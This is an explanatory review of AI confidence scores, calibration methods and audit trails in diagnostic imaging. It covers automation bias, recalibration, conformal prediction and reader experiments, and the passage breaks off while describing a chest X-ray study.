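# Confidence scores and audit trails in AI-assisted diagnostic imaging: what they disclose and whether they change clinicians' decisions

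## What are confidence scores and audit trails, and what are they meant to do?

In diagnostic imaging, clinicians look for disease in pictures of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, mammograms, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Many hospitals now also run software, mostly built on neural networks, that analyses the same pictures and produces its own result. Because the software is sometimes wrong, the reader (the clinician who interprets the image, usually a radiologist) has to decide in each case how much weight to give its result.

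A confidence score is any number or label that an AI tool displays to show how strong a result is. It may or may not be a probability. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what the tool produced, who saw it and what the clinician then decided. Advocates of confidence scores expect clinicians to rely on the AI when the score is high and to check it when the score is low. Advocates of audit trails expect clinicians to take more care when they may have to answer for a decision, and expect hospitals to be able to trace the source of an error afterwards. These are mostly claims about how clinicians behave, so experiments can test them.

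### One scan, from the order to the signed report

Suppose a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a persistent cough. The order goes into the radiology department's information system, and a radiographer takes the X-ray. The machine sends it to the hospital's image archive, where it joins a worklist of studies waiting to be read. A radiologist opens the X-ray, compares it with any older images, dictates a report and signs it. The report then goes back to the family doctor.

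An AI tool can scan incoming studies before anyone has looked at them and move the urgent ones up the worklist. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes one hospital deployment in which this kind of triage cut the average wait for a report on CT scans showing a clot in the lungs from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The person reading the scans may see no score, but when a scan is flagged at the top of the list, they already know that the software found something in it.

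More often, the output appears beside the image while the reader works. British guidance, which AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow* summarises, requires the analysis to be complete and in the archive before the reader starts. A confidence score matters most in this arrangement because the reader sees it while still deciding.

The tool can also be used after the clinician has read the image. Software can compare the dictated report with the AI's findings and raise an alert only where the two differ. In a 2023 prospective study of breast screening, AI checked mammograms that two human readers had already cleared, and the suspicious ones went to an arbitrator. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. With designs like these, the hospital has a record of the clinician's interpretation before the AI's output appears, called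 a pre-AI read, which is important for finding out how the AI affected the decision.

AI products differ in what they show the reader. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a commercial system on Swedish mammograms. It labelled each examination as a whole positive or negative and placed markers on the image. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, covered an experiment with another mammography tool. That tool outlined suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100, but displayed only regions that scored 10 or more. Readers could not tell whether a breast without an outline had scored 0 or 9. Some chest X-ray algorithms list a probability for each of several diseases.

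A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It shows where those parts are but not how confident the system is in its output. Newer systems draft the text of the report, and the wording may be the only hint of confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent prose conveys more assurance than the analysis behind it warrants. None of the studies the review found had tested this.

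### Following the machine too much, or too little

Aviation psychologists encountered automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, before radiologists did. Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, describes several years of work on it. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid missed it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong prompt without checking it against other information, or despite that information.

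One of the experiments in that report shows both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target and watch gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response. On six of the 100 events the monitor gave no prompt, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for the students without a monitor. On another six events the monitor gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always right and that the monitor was not.

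In the same experiment, the students with the monitor still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can therefore raise average performance while introducing errors that nobody would have made alone. The students also underrated the monitor, guessing that it gave notice of about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so their errors are hard to attribute to an inflated opinion of it.

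Both errors occur in imaging. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, describes errors of omission in a study of computer-aided mammography. Clinicians failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed, and in ambiguous cases they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports errors of commission. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The very experienced readers' assessments did not change.

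The opposite failing is automation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, define automation bias as giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect as giving it too little. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, uses the related term algorithmic aversion for readers who reject what the software offers. A safeguard against automation bias could easily produce neglect instead. For example, a warning that made readers distrust everything on the screen would stop them from following good advice as well as bad.

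The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the AI whether or not it is right. A reader who always agrees with an AI that is right in 95 cases out of 100 will also be right in 95, but will have caught none of its five errors and exercised no judgement. Agreement rates have a similar weakness, because a reader who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may have already thought the same thing, and these can't be told apart without a pre-AI read. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance also comes from non-experts, with novices tested in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis gathered.

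### The reasoning behind the two proposals

Both proposals came up after a mammography experiment at University Hospital Cologne. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, for instance by giving the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* listed much the same remedies that year for software that plans radiation treatment. The Cologne experiment varied whether the suggestion was correct and did not test any of these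 safeguards.

The argument for showing a probability can be made exact with the decision model that Agarwal and colleagues use. The reader does not know whether disease is present but gives it some probability *p*. A false alarm has a cost, *c*(FP), and so does a missed disease, *c*(FN). The reader should call the case positive when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c*(FP) / *c*(FN).

If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reader should call the case positive when the odds of disease exceed 1/9, which is a probability above 10%. An AI result that moves the reader's estimate from 4% to 15% should then change the decision, but one that moves it from 40% to 60% should not. The label "abnormal" alone gives the reader very little idea of how far to revise their estimate. A reader who combines the information correctly does at least as well, on average, with the AI's probability as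 without it, because they give useless information no weight.

So the argument that disclosure helps an ideal reader is close to a proof, but it rests on two premises that could fail in practice. The first is that the scores are calibrated, meaning that disease is present in about 80% of the cases given a score of 80%. The second is that the reader combines the score properly with what they already know, which people do not reliably do with probabilities.

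The argument for an audit trail starts with the reader's existing responsibility for the decision. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, liability does not pass to the AI system so long as a clinician makes the final decision. But a signed report may contain only the conclusion. With a fuller record, a colleague reviewing a missed cancer could see that the reader had dismissed a lesion the AI marked, or had abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Readers who expect such a review might check more carefully. Dratsch spoke of feeling accountable but did not mention logs, so it is a further assumption that logs would produce that feeling. Readers might also agree with the AI to protect themselves, if wrongly overruling it looks worse on file than wrongly agreeing with it. The audit trail would then encourage the bias it was supposed to prevent.

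A log could help trace errors even if it never changed how readers behaved. In a presentation on connecting AI to reporting systems, Kammerer (2025) gave clinical workflow and statistical monitoring as the reasons for passing on readers' assessments of AI findings. Software makers had identified the need for this at a joint test in Trieste in 2024. IHE, which writes technical profiles for exchanging medical data, published a trial-use profile for these assessments on 12 June 2025 (IHE, 2025).

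Disclosure seems most valuable in complex cases. A case may be complex because the image shows several abnormalities, the signs are ambiguous, the disease is rare, or the patient's history is missing. A radiologist can check an AI's finding of an obvious fracture by looking at the bone. In a complex case, looking at the image settles less, so a separate indication of how reliable the AI's output is becomes more useful. Missing history also limits the AI. Radiologists' diagnoses improved when Agarwal and colleagues gave them the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, but the AI had none of that information. A confidence score of 70% may therefore be well founded on the image alone and still be wrong for a particular patient.

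*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warned in 2019 that a usually reliable system may keep making confident errors when given an unfamiliar kind of input, instead of failing safely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists task complexity, heavy workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The confidence score may therefore be least reliable on complex or unfamiliar cases, where a busy reader is most likely to depend on it.

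### How researchers test such claims

Researchers decide whether a reader or an AI was wrong by comparing each with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For cancer, the standard may come from a biopsy or a period of follow-up; Al-Bazzaz and colleagues followed women for two years. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist selectively, so Agarwal and colleagues pooled the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. In their experiment, a reader or an AI was wrong if it disagreed with that panel.

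Given a standard, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers call positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they call negative. Both are useful because a reader can always raise sensitivity by calling more cases positive. In a 2025 study of prostate MRI with 61 readers and 360 examinations, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

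The standard experiment is the reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had clinicians read and discuss mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later, when their memories of the cases had had time to fade. The design is common. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 67 that compared diagnoses with and without AI, of which 42 had several readers or had the same clinicians work both ways. The design isolates the effect of the display well. But half of the Swedish women in Al-Bazzaz's set had cancer, whereas nearly all women in real screening are healthy, and readers who see cancer so often may become more inclined to suspect it. Participants also know that no patient will suffer from a mistake, which is a particular drawback for studying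 accountability.

A good AI tool makes few errors, so experimenters may have to wait a long time to see how readers handle them. Many therefore use sham AI, writing the outputs themselves and presenting them as coming from an AI tool. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. This method lets experimenters compare how the same readers respond to right and wrong advice.

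The study does not show how often AI misleads radiologists in a clinic, because the experimenters chose the error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the study measured responses to purported advice, not to a deployed product. In practice, the bias could be smaller if readers learn the tendencies of a tool they use daily. It could also be larger, because people are least likely to catch the errors of a system that is usually right, and a 30% error rate is high enough to alert an attentive reader.

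Measured rates of automation bias also depend on how a study scores responses. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which included mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI. The evidence also covers some kinds of imaging much better than others. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the controlled experiments on automation bias come from mammography, chest radiography and pathology, and that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live ultrasound scan.

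A proper test of the Cologne proposals would compare readers with and without each feature, which the Cologne study did not do. Readers who see a confidence score should accept more of the AI's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones than readers who see the same outputs without a score. Readers who know that their decisions stay on record should catch more of the AI's errors than readers who do not, without rejecting more of its correct results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Such displays helped in 38 of them, but 22 showed that the format mattered, with some formats adding to readers' mental load or leading them to over-rely on the AI. Accountability was often discussed in the literature they reviewed but rarely tested in experiments. In aviation research from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported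 in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance.

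## What does the number on the screen mean, and when is it right?

The case for showing readers a probability depends first on whether it is calibrated. Many imaging products display numbers that are not calibrated for the reader's patients, either because the numbers are not probabilities of disease or because they are probabilities for a different population.

### Several quantities under one name

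An image classifier usually produces a number *p* between 0 and 1 for each disease, and its developers train it so that *p* behaves like a probability. Some tools display *p* unchanged. Others convert it into a score, a category or a measure of doubt, and the result can look just like a percentage.

Genius AI Detection, made by Hologic for three-dimensional mammograms, gives each suspicious lesion a score from 1 to 100. The whole examination receives its highest lesion score, or 0 if the software found no lesion. In *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD*, Kshirsagar and Smith (2024), who both work for Hologic, warn that neither score is a probability of malignancy. They projected the scores of examinations with known outcomes onto a screening population with 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and estimated that about 1 in 35 women with a score of 80 would have cancer, compared with about 1 in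 2,800 with a score of 0.

Even if the lesion scores were probabilities, the highest one could understate the chance that at least one lesion was malignant. If two lesions each had an independent 30% chance of being malignant, that chance would be 51%, but the examination would score 30. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, another mammography tool, also takes the highest lesion score. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study, calls the result an abnormality score, whereas *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* describes the lesion scores of a nearly identical version as malignancy probabilities. A reader who learned about the tool from the second paper would expect the number to be a probability.

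Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical, sorts examinations into categories from 1 to 10 by looking up the highest region score in a proprietary table, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. In version 1.7.2, the categories are set so that about 10% of mammograms without cancer fall into each, according to Innolitics, which reproduces US clearance summaries. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, about 99 of the 994 without cancer will therefore be in category 10. Even if all six women with cancer are also in that category, only about 6% of the women in it have cancer.

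Transpara calls its highest risk group "elevated", but the share of women in that group has varied. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* applies the term to category 10 of version 1.7.0, or roughly a tenth of examinations. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied version 1.7.4-A at an American hospital, where the term covered 3.1% of women with no history of breast surgery and no biopsy clips. An "elevated" result from the later version is therefore a stronger warning.

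A tool may also display how far *p* is from the point where its answer would change. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports an experiment with knee X-rays that displayed this distance as |2*p* − 1|. A *p* of 0.8 appears as 60% confidence that the knee is diseased, and a *p* of 0.2 appears as 60% confidence that it is healthy. A *p* of 0.5 appears as 0%, which someone expecting a probability of disease would read as a firm all-clear.

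An uncertainty estimate is a separate measure of how reliable the prediction is for a particular case. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, describe a model that wrongly predicts lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916, for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. A second network rebuilds the patient's data from the compressed version that the classifier uses. The uncertainty is the size of the errors in the rebuilt data, with more weight on the features that matter most to the prediction, so it is not a probability. The method assumes that patients whose data is hard to rebuild are unlike those in the training data. It can also show which feature contributed most, in this case smoking. An oncologist who saw the result pointed out that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough, because it left out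 how much the man smoked.

Finally, a language model that reads images can write a percentage when asked. It generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its answer.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *x*,

P(disease | score = *x*) = *x*.

Few patients receive exactly the same score, so researchers sort the scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its patients who have the disease. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

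ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |observed share in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|.

Suppose an AI tool gives 100 cases a score of 90%, and 75 of them have the disease. It gives another 100 cases a score of 20%, and 20 of them have it. The scores are off by 0.15 in the first bin and by 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the cases, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

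The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for disease and 0 for health:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

The Brier score for the same 200 cases is 0.185. If the tool had given the first group 75% instead of 90%, the ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to about 0.174. The Brier score would stay above zero because it also penalises a tool for failing to separate diseased from healthy patients.

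Discrimination, the ability to rank diseased cases above healthy ones, would not change. The AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. In this example it is about 0.78 whether the first group gets 90% or 75%, because only the order of the scores matters. A tool that gave every diseased patient 51% and every healthy patient 49% would have a perfect AUC of 1 but an ECE of 0.49. Giving everyone the average rate of disease would bring the ECE to 0, but the scores would be useless for telling diseased patients from healthy ones.

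Real models can also rank patients almost equally well but differ in how accurate their probabilities are. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. On the new images, the networks ranked patients for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.855 and 0.853, but their ECEs were 0.181 and 0.100. A hospital choosing between them by AUC would have had no reason to prefer the second, whose probabilities were much closer to the truth.

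A low ECE can also mislead a reader who is deciding whether to overrule the AI, because the AI may still be confident when it is wrong. For collapsed lung (pneumothorax), the first network had an ECE of only 0.022 on the new images, but when it was wrong, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 83%. Pneumothorax is rare, so the many healthy patients with correctly low scores probably outweigh the few confident mistakes in the average.

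The second network's heatmap centred on the upper right lung in all eight of its confident false alarms for pneumothorax and in 15 of its 18 confident, correct detections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in the Stanford images and was matching that location, though they describe the evidence as qualitative. Such a shortcut works well at the hospital where the network learned it, but the network's confidence scores may stay just as high at a hospital where the shortcut fails.

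### The same score in a different population

Developers often test AI tools on image collections in which disease is far more common than in the clinic. iCAD's *ProFound AI® Digital Breast Tomosynthesis (DBT) Software* (2024), the manual for another mammography tool, says that its percentages are probabilities of malignancy in a population where half the cases are cancers, and warns that they will generally exceed the real probability in screening. But it also describes the scores as a relative level of suspicion, and elsewhere as showing how hard it was for the algorithm to decide. A score of 10% would mean a probably benign finding if the score is a probability, but a difficult one if it shows how hard the decision was.

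Bayes' rule converts a score from one population to another. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

A result's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. If half the people tested have the disease, the odds of disease before the test are 1. A calibrated score of 80% raises the odds to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so its likelihood ratio is 4. In screening with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the odds before the test are 6 / 994, or about 0.006. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of about 0.024, a probability of about 2.4%.

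A probability of 2.4% is still four times the average woman's risk, so the score is informative. But with the 10% threshold from the earlier example, a probability of 80% would justify recall and 2.4% would not, unless the reader saw something else on the image.

The conversion is valid only if prevalence alone has changed, and scores are distributed as before among both diseased and healthy patients. iCAD's manual allows a rough check. For each of five combinations of scanner and image-reconstruction software, it gives the estimated number of cancers at each score in a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000.

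| Case score | Hologic standard | Hologic high-resolution | GE | Siemens EMPIRE | Siemens standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| 70–79 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 185.3 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| 80–89 | 156.6 | 84.2 | no healthy cases | 81.9 | 47.2 |
| 90–100 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 123.7 | 82.1 | 52.2 |

*Expected cancers per 1,000 examinations with each score, from iCAD's manual.*

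A score in the seventies corresponds to a cancer rate of about 2% on one type of equipment and more than 18% on another. On standard Hologic images, women scoring in the eighties are three times as likely to have cancer as women scoring 90 or more, although a higher score is supposed to mean greater suspicion. Chance probably explains much of this reversal. The Hologic sample had 733 examinations without cancer, and under 1% of healthy women are expected to score in the eighties, so a few images could change the estimate substantially. Even so, a reader at a hospital with GE scanners should not interpret a score of 75 the same way as a colleague with Siemens scanners.

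Disease prevalence rarely changes on its own. For example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanners, patient population and disease prevalence as differences between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

The same score can also correspond to different cancer rates in different patients at a single hospital. Ambinder and colleagues examined 24,427 screening mammograms read with Transpara and followed the women for at least a year. In the elevated category, the manufacturer expects 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The study found 136 per 1,000 among women without previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, 48.5 among women who had had breast surgery, and 49.4 among those with a clip left by an earlier biopsy. The last two groups had only 17 cancers between them in this category, so their exact rates are uncertain, but each rate was clearly lower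 than that of the other women.

The gap reflects a difference in the likelihood ratio rather than in prevalence, since cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at around 8 per 1,000. The software classed 2.7% of the cancer-free women in the main group as elevated, but 5.9% of those with previous surgery and 6.2% of those with clips, perhaps because scars and metal markers can resemble disease. Dividing the share of cancers it classed as elevated by these rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 18 for the main group and about 7 for the other two. A single conversion table for the whole hospital would therefore overstate the risk for women with previous surgery or clips, who made up a fifth of those screened.

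By contrast, the manufacturer's estimate for the intermediate category was too low. It was 4 cancers per 1,000, but radiologists found 10.4 per 1,000 among the women in the main group. A reader who relied on the published figure would have underestimated the risk for a third of the women in that group.

### Correcting the scores

Recalibration leaves the network alone and changes the numbers that come out of it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number, the temperature *T*:

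new odds = (old odds)<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%. To find *T*, developers try different values on cases with known diagnoses that the network has not trained on. They keep the value that gives the correct diagnoses the highest probabilities overall.

In the example above, 75 of the 100 cases scored at 90% were diseased. The odds for 90% are 9. With *T* = 2, the new odds are the square root of 9, which is 3, and the score becomes 75%, exactly as it should. But the same temperature turns the correct 20% of the second group into 33%. One number cannot repair both groups. Platt scaling has two, a power and a multiplier:

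new odds = *c* × (old odds)<sup>*a*</sup>.

With *a* at about 0.69 and *c* at about 0.65, the 90% becomes 75% and the 20% stays the same. The correction for prevalence is the special case in which *a* is 1 and *c* is the odds of disease in the new population divided by the odds in the old one. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any curve that never slopes downwards, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

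Zhang and colleagues tested whether a correction made at one hospital still works at another. They fitted temperatures of 0.75 to 0.82 on 202 Stanford images, which means the networks' confidence had been slightly too low there. A temperature of 0.8 turns 90% into 94%. Applying the correction to images from the other hospital system barely changed the ECE in any of four comparisons (two networks and two diseases). The average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four, for example from 72% to 76% for the first network on pleural effusion. The correction had raised the networks' confidence, but they were less accurate on the new images, where their AUCs were 7 to 13 percentage points lower. The temperatures may also have been imprecise because they were fitted on only 202 images.

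A hospital can avoid relying on a calibration from another population by recalibrating the scores on its own patients. This requires images with confirmed outcomes, which accumulate slowly in screening. At 6 cancers per 1,000, a sample of 200 mammograms contains about one cancer, too few to fit a calibration curve. Ambinder and colleagues had seven months of examinations from a large hospital and at least another year of follow-up, but found fewer than ten cancers in the elevated category for each group with altered breasts. Correcting only for prevalence takes much less data, because the hospital just needs to know how common the disease is among its patients, but it must assume that the likelihood ratios are the same for them. A software update or a new scanner may change the scores and make the correction obsolete.

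None of these methods can improve the ranking. If a healthy patient scores higher than a patient with cancer, temperature scaling and Platt scaling preserve that order, and isotonic regression can at best turn it into a tie. To rank patients more accurately, a tool needs information that the score does not contain.

### Estimating the doubt about a single case

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Its members tend to agree on images like those they trained on and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built one with five members to estimate whether a lump in the thyroid gland is malignant. They recalibrated each member, averaged the five probabilities, and measured the disagreement by mutual information:

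MI = H(average *p*) − average of H(*p*<sub>m</sub>),

where *p*<sub>m</sub> is the probability from member *m* and H(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). The function H is largest when *q* is 0.5 and zero when *q* is 0 or 1.

Suppose all five networks in the ensemble give a patient 60%. The average is 60% and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose three networks give 90% and two give 15%. The average is again 60%, but the mutual information is about 0.31. In the first case, the image itself is probably ambiguous, and another network would be unlikely to help. In the second, the answer depends on which network is used. A display that shows only the average makes the two cases look the same.

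Sadib and colleagues used the disagreement to decide when the software should leave an image to a radiologist. It did so for images with high mutual information or intermediate probabilities, and made a suggestion about needle biopsy only for the rest. On 5,000 images from the collection they used to build the system, it left 31% to the radiologist and advised against biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules. The ECE was 0.0138.

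They then froze the system and applied it to 614 images from a different collection. The ECE rose to 0.1899 and the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Malignant nodules were less common in the second collection (38% against 71%), but the AUC does not depend on prevalence, so the images must have differed in other ways too. The system sent 83.7% of the new images to a radiologist. Part of the increase in referrals comes from a stricter setting, which would have sent about half of the original collection to the radiologist for disagreement alone. Deferring this many images may prevent some confident errors in an unfamiliar hospital, but it also leaves radiologists with most of the work that the software was supposed to save.

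It is less clear that a separate uncertainty estimate adds much to *p*. On the original thyroid images, mutual information was worse at identifying errors than a simpler measure based only on how far the final probability was from certainty. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared several methods on health-survey records. For predicting lung cancer, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.69 for their own method and 0.68 for entropy, the function H applied to the model's own prediction. It was 0.30 for Monte Carlo dropout, a common method that runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. For an ensemble it was 0.18 and varied greatly between runs. They also report better results for their method than for ensembles on two collections of medical images. A hospital that is offered a tool with an uncertainty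 display could reasonably ask whether the display detects errors better than the probability does.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and the method then has three steps:

1. Take *n* cases with known diagnoses that the network has not trained on. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis.
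2. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*. With 99 cases and α = 10%, it is the 90th.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of 15% or more. One chest X-ray might produce "pneumonia" and another "pneumonia or heart failure", so a longer list indicates greater doubt. The guarantee is

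P(the true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α.

It holds for any network, even a badly calibrated one. The only condition is that the new patient and the *n* earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same population.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so when a disease is rare, a tool can meet it while missing every case. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a tool that lists only "healthy" for everybody is right 99.4% of the time, which satisfies even a 99% guarantee. Developers can prevent this by running the procedure separately for each diagnosis, so that the guarantee applies specifically to women with cancer. A useful 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 earlier cancers, which at this rate means around 3,200 screening examinations. Hospitals could do the same for patient groups, such as women with previous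 surgery, but each group needs enough cases of its own.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to lists that name only one diagnosis. Suppose half of the lists contain both "cancer" and "healthy". Those lists are always right, but they don't help a reader tell which diagnosis is correct. The other half then need to be right only 80% of the time for the guarantee to hold at 90% overall. A reader who took "90% guaranteed" to describe a single-diagnosis list would be relying on it too much.

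A new hospital or scanner breaks the exchangeability condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. Conformal prediction therefore shares a weakness with temperature scaling, since both depend on recent local cases with known outcomes. Its advantage is that, where such cases exist, the guarantee is exact and needs no assumption about how the network works.

### Language models that read images

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, and some draft reports. Developers can get a confidence score from such a model in at least two ways. They can ask it for a percentage, or they can have it answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

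In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models on three collections of questions about medical images, mostly from radiology. For the main comparison, they had each model answer every question 20 times and used the agreement among its answers as the measure of confidence. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were usually more accurate but no better calibrated, and asking the models to reason step by step made little or no difference. The largest model had 38 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how the biggest commercial systems would perform.

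Recalibration with Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the medium-sized models' stated percentages from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers such as yes or no, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because nearly all of an overconfident model's answers fall into one or two bins near 100%, which makes the ECE unreliable. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the remaining error was about 0.10. Byun and colleagues also fitted and tested the correction on questions from the same collections, so they did not test whether it would survive a change of hospital, as temperature scaling failed to do in the chest X-ray experiment.

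Even a well-calibrated percentage may not help a reader find the errors. On fixed-answer questions, the percentages from InternVL3-8B, one of the medium-sized models, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Platt scaling adjusts the percentages without reordering them, so it left the AUC unchanged. After recalibration, such a model would show nearly the same number beside every answer, roughly equal to its overall accuracy. Byun and colleagues raised the AUC by adding a second signal, which estimates whether an answer is grounded in the image. The average gain across all eight models was 5.3 percentage points, and most of it came from open questions.

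A model can give a confident answer without using the image, for instance because the wording of the question makes one answer likely. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, propose testing for this by replacing the patient's image with another real one, chosen so that the model's answer goes from correct to incorrect, and checking whether the model's confidence drops. They also warn that training a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time may drive the stated values close to 0% or 100%. Their method trains the two separately, and it improved calibration without making the answers less accurate.

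A correct confidence score is harder to define for a drafted report, because a whole report is seldom simply right or wrong. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) presents a training method called ConRad and counts a model as calibrated if reports with a stated confidence of *x* have an average quality of *x*, where quality may be, for example, similarity in meaning to a radiologist's report. A confidence of 90% therefore means an expected quality of 90%, not a 90% chance that the report is free of errors. A draft could match nine of the ten sentences in a radiologist's report, omit the tumour described in the tenth, and still be correctly scored at 90%. ConRad can also score each sentence separately, which directs the reader to doubtful statements, but a finding that the model left out has no sentence to score.

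## Do readers diagnose better when they see the AI's probability?

The case for showing a probability also assumes that readers combine it properly with what they see in the image. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a large chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for some patients and not for others. On average, seeing the probabilities did not bring their diagnoses closer to those of an expert panel. The AI dates from 2019. The researchers first released these results in July 2023 and reached the same conclusion in their August 2026 revision.

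### How the experiment worked

The 227 radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 Stanford patients. Most of them worked for teleradiology companies, which interpret scans remotely for hospitals. They read each X-ray by itself, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. This two-by-two design measures what the history and the AI each contribute, and whether having one makes the other more useful.

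The AI, a neural network trained on the CheXpert collection, displayed a probability for each of several diseases. Readers used a slider to give their own probability for each disease and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

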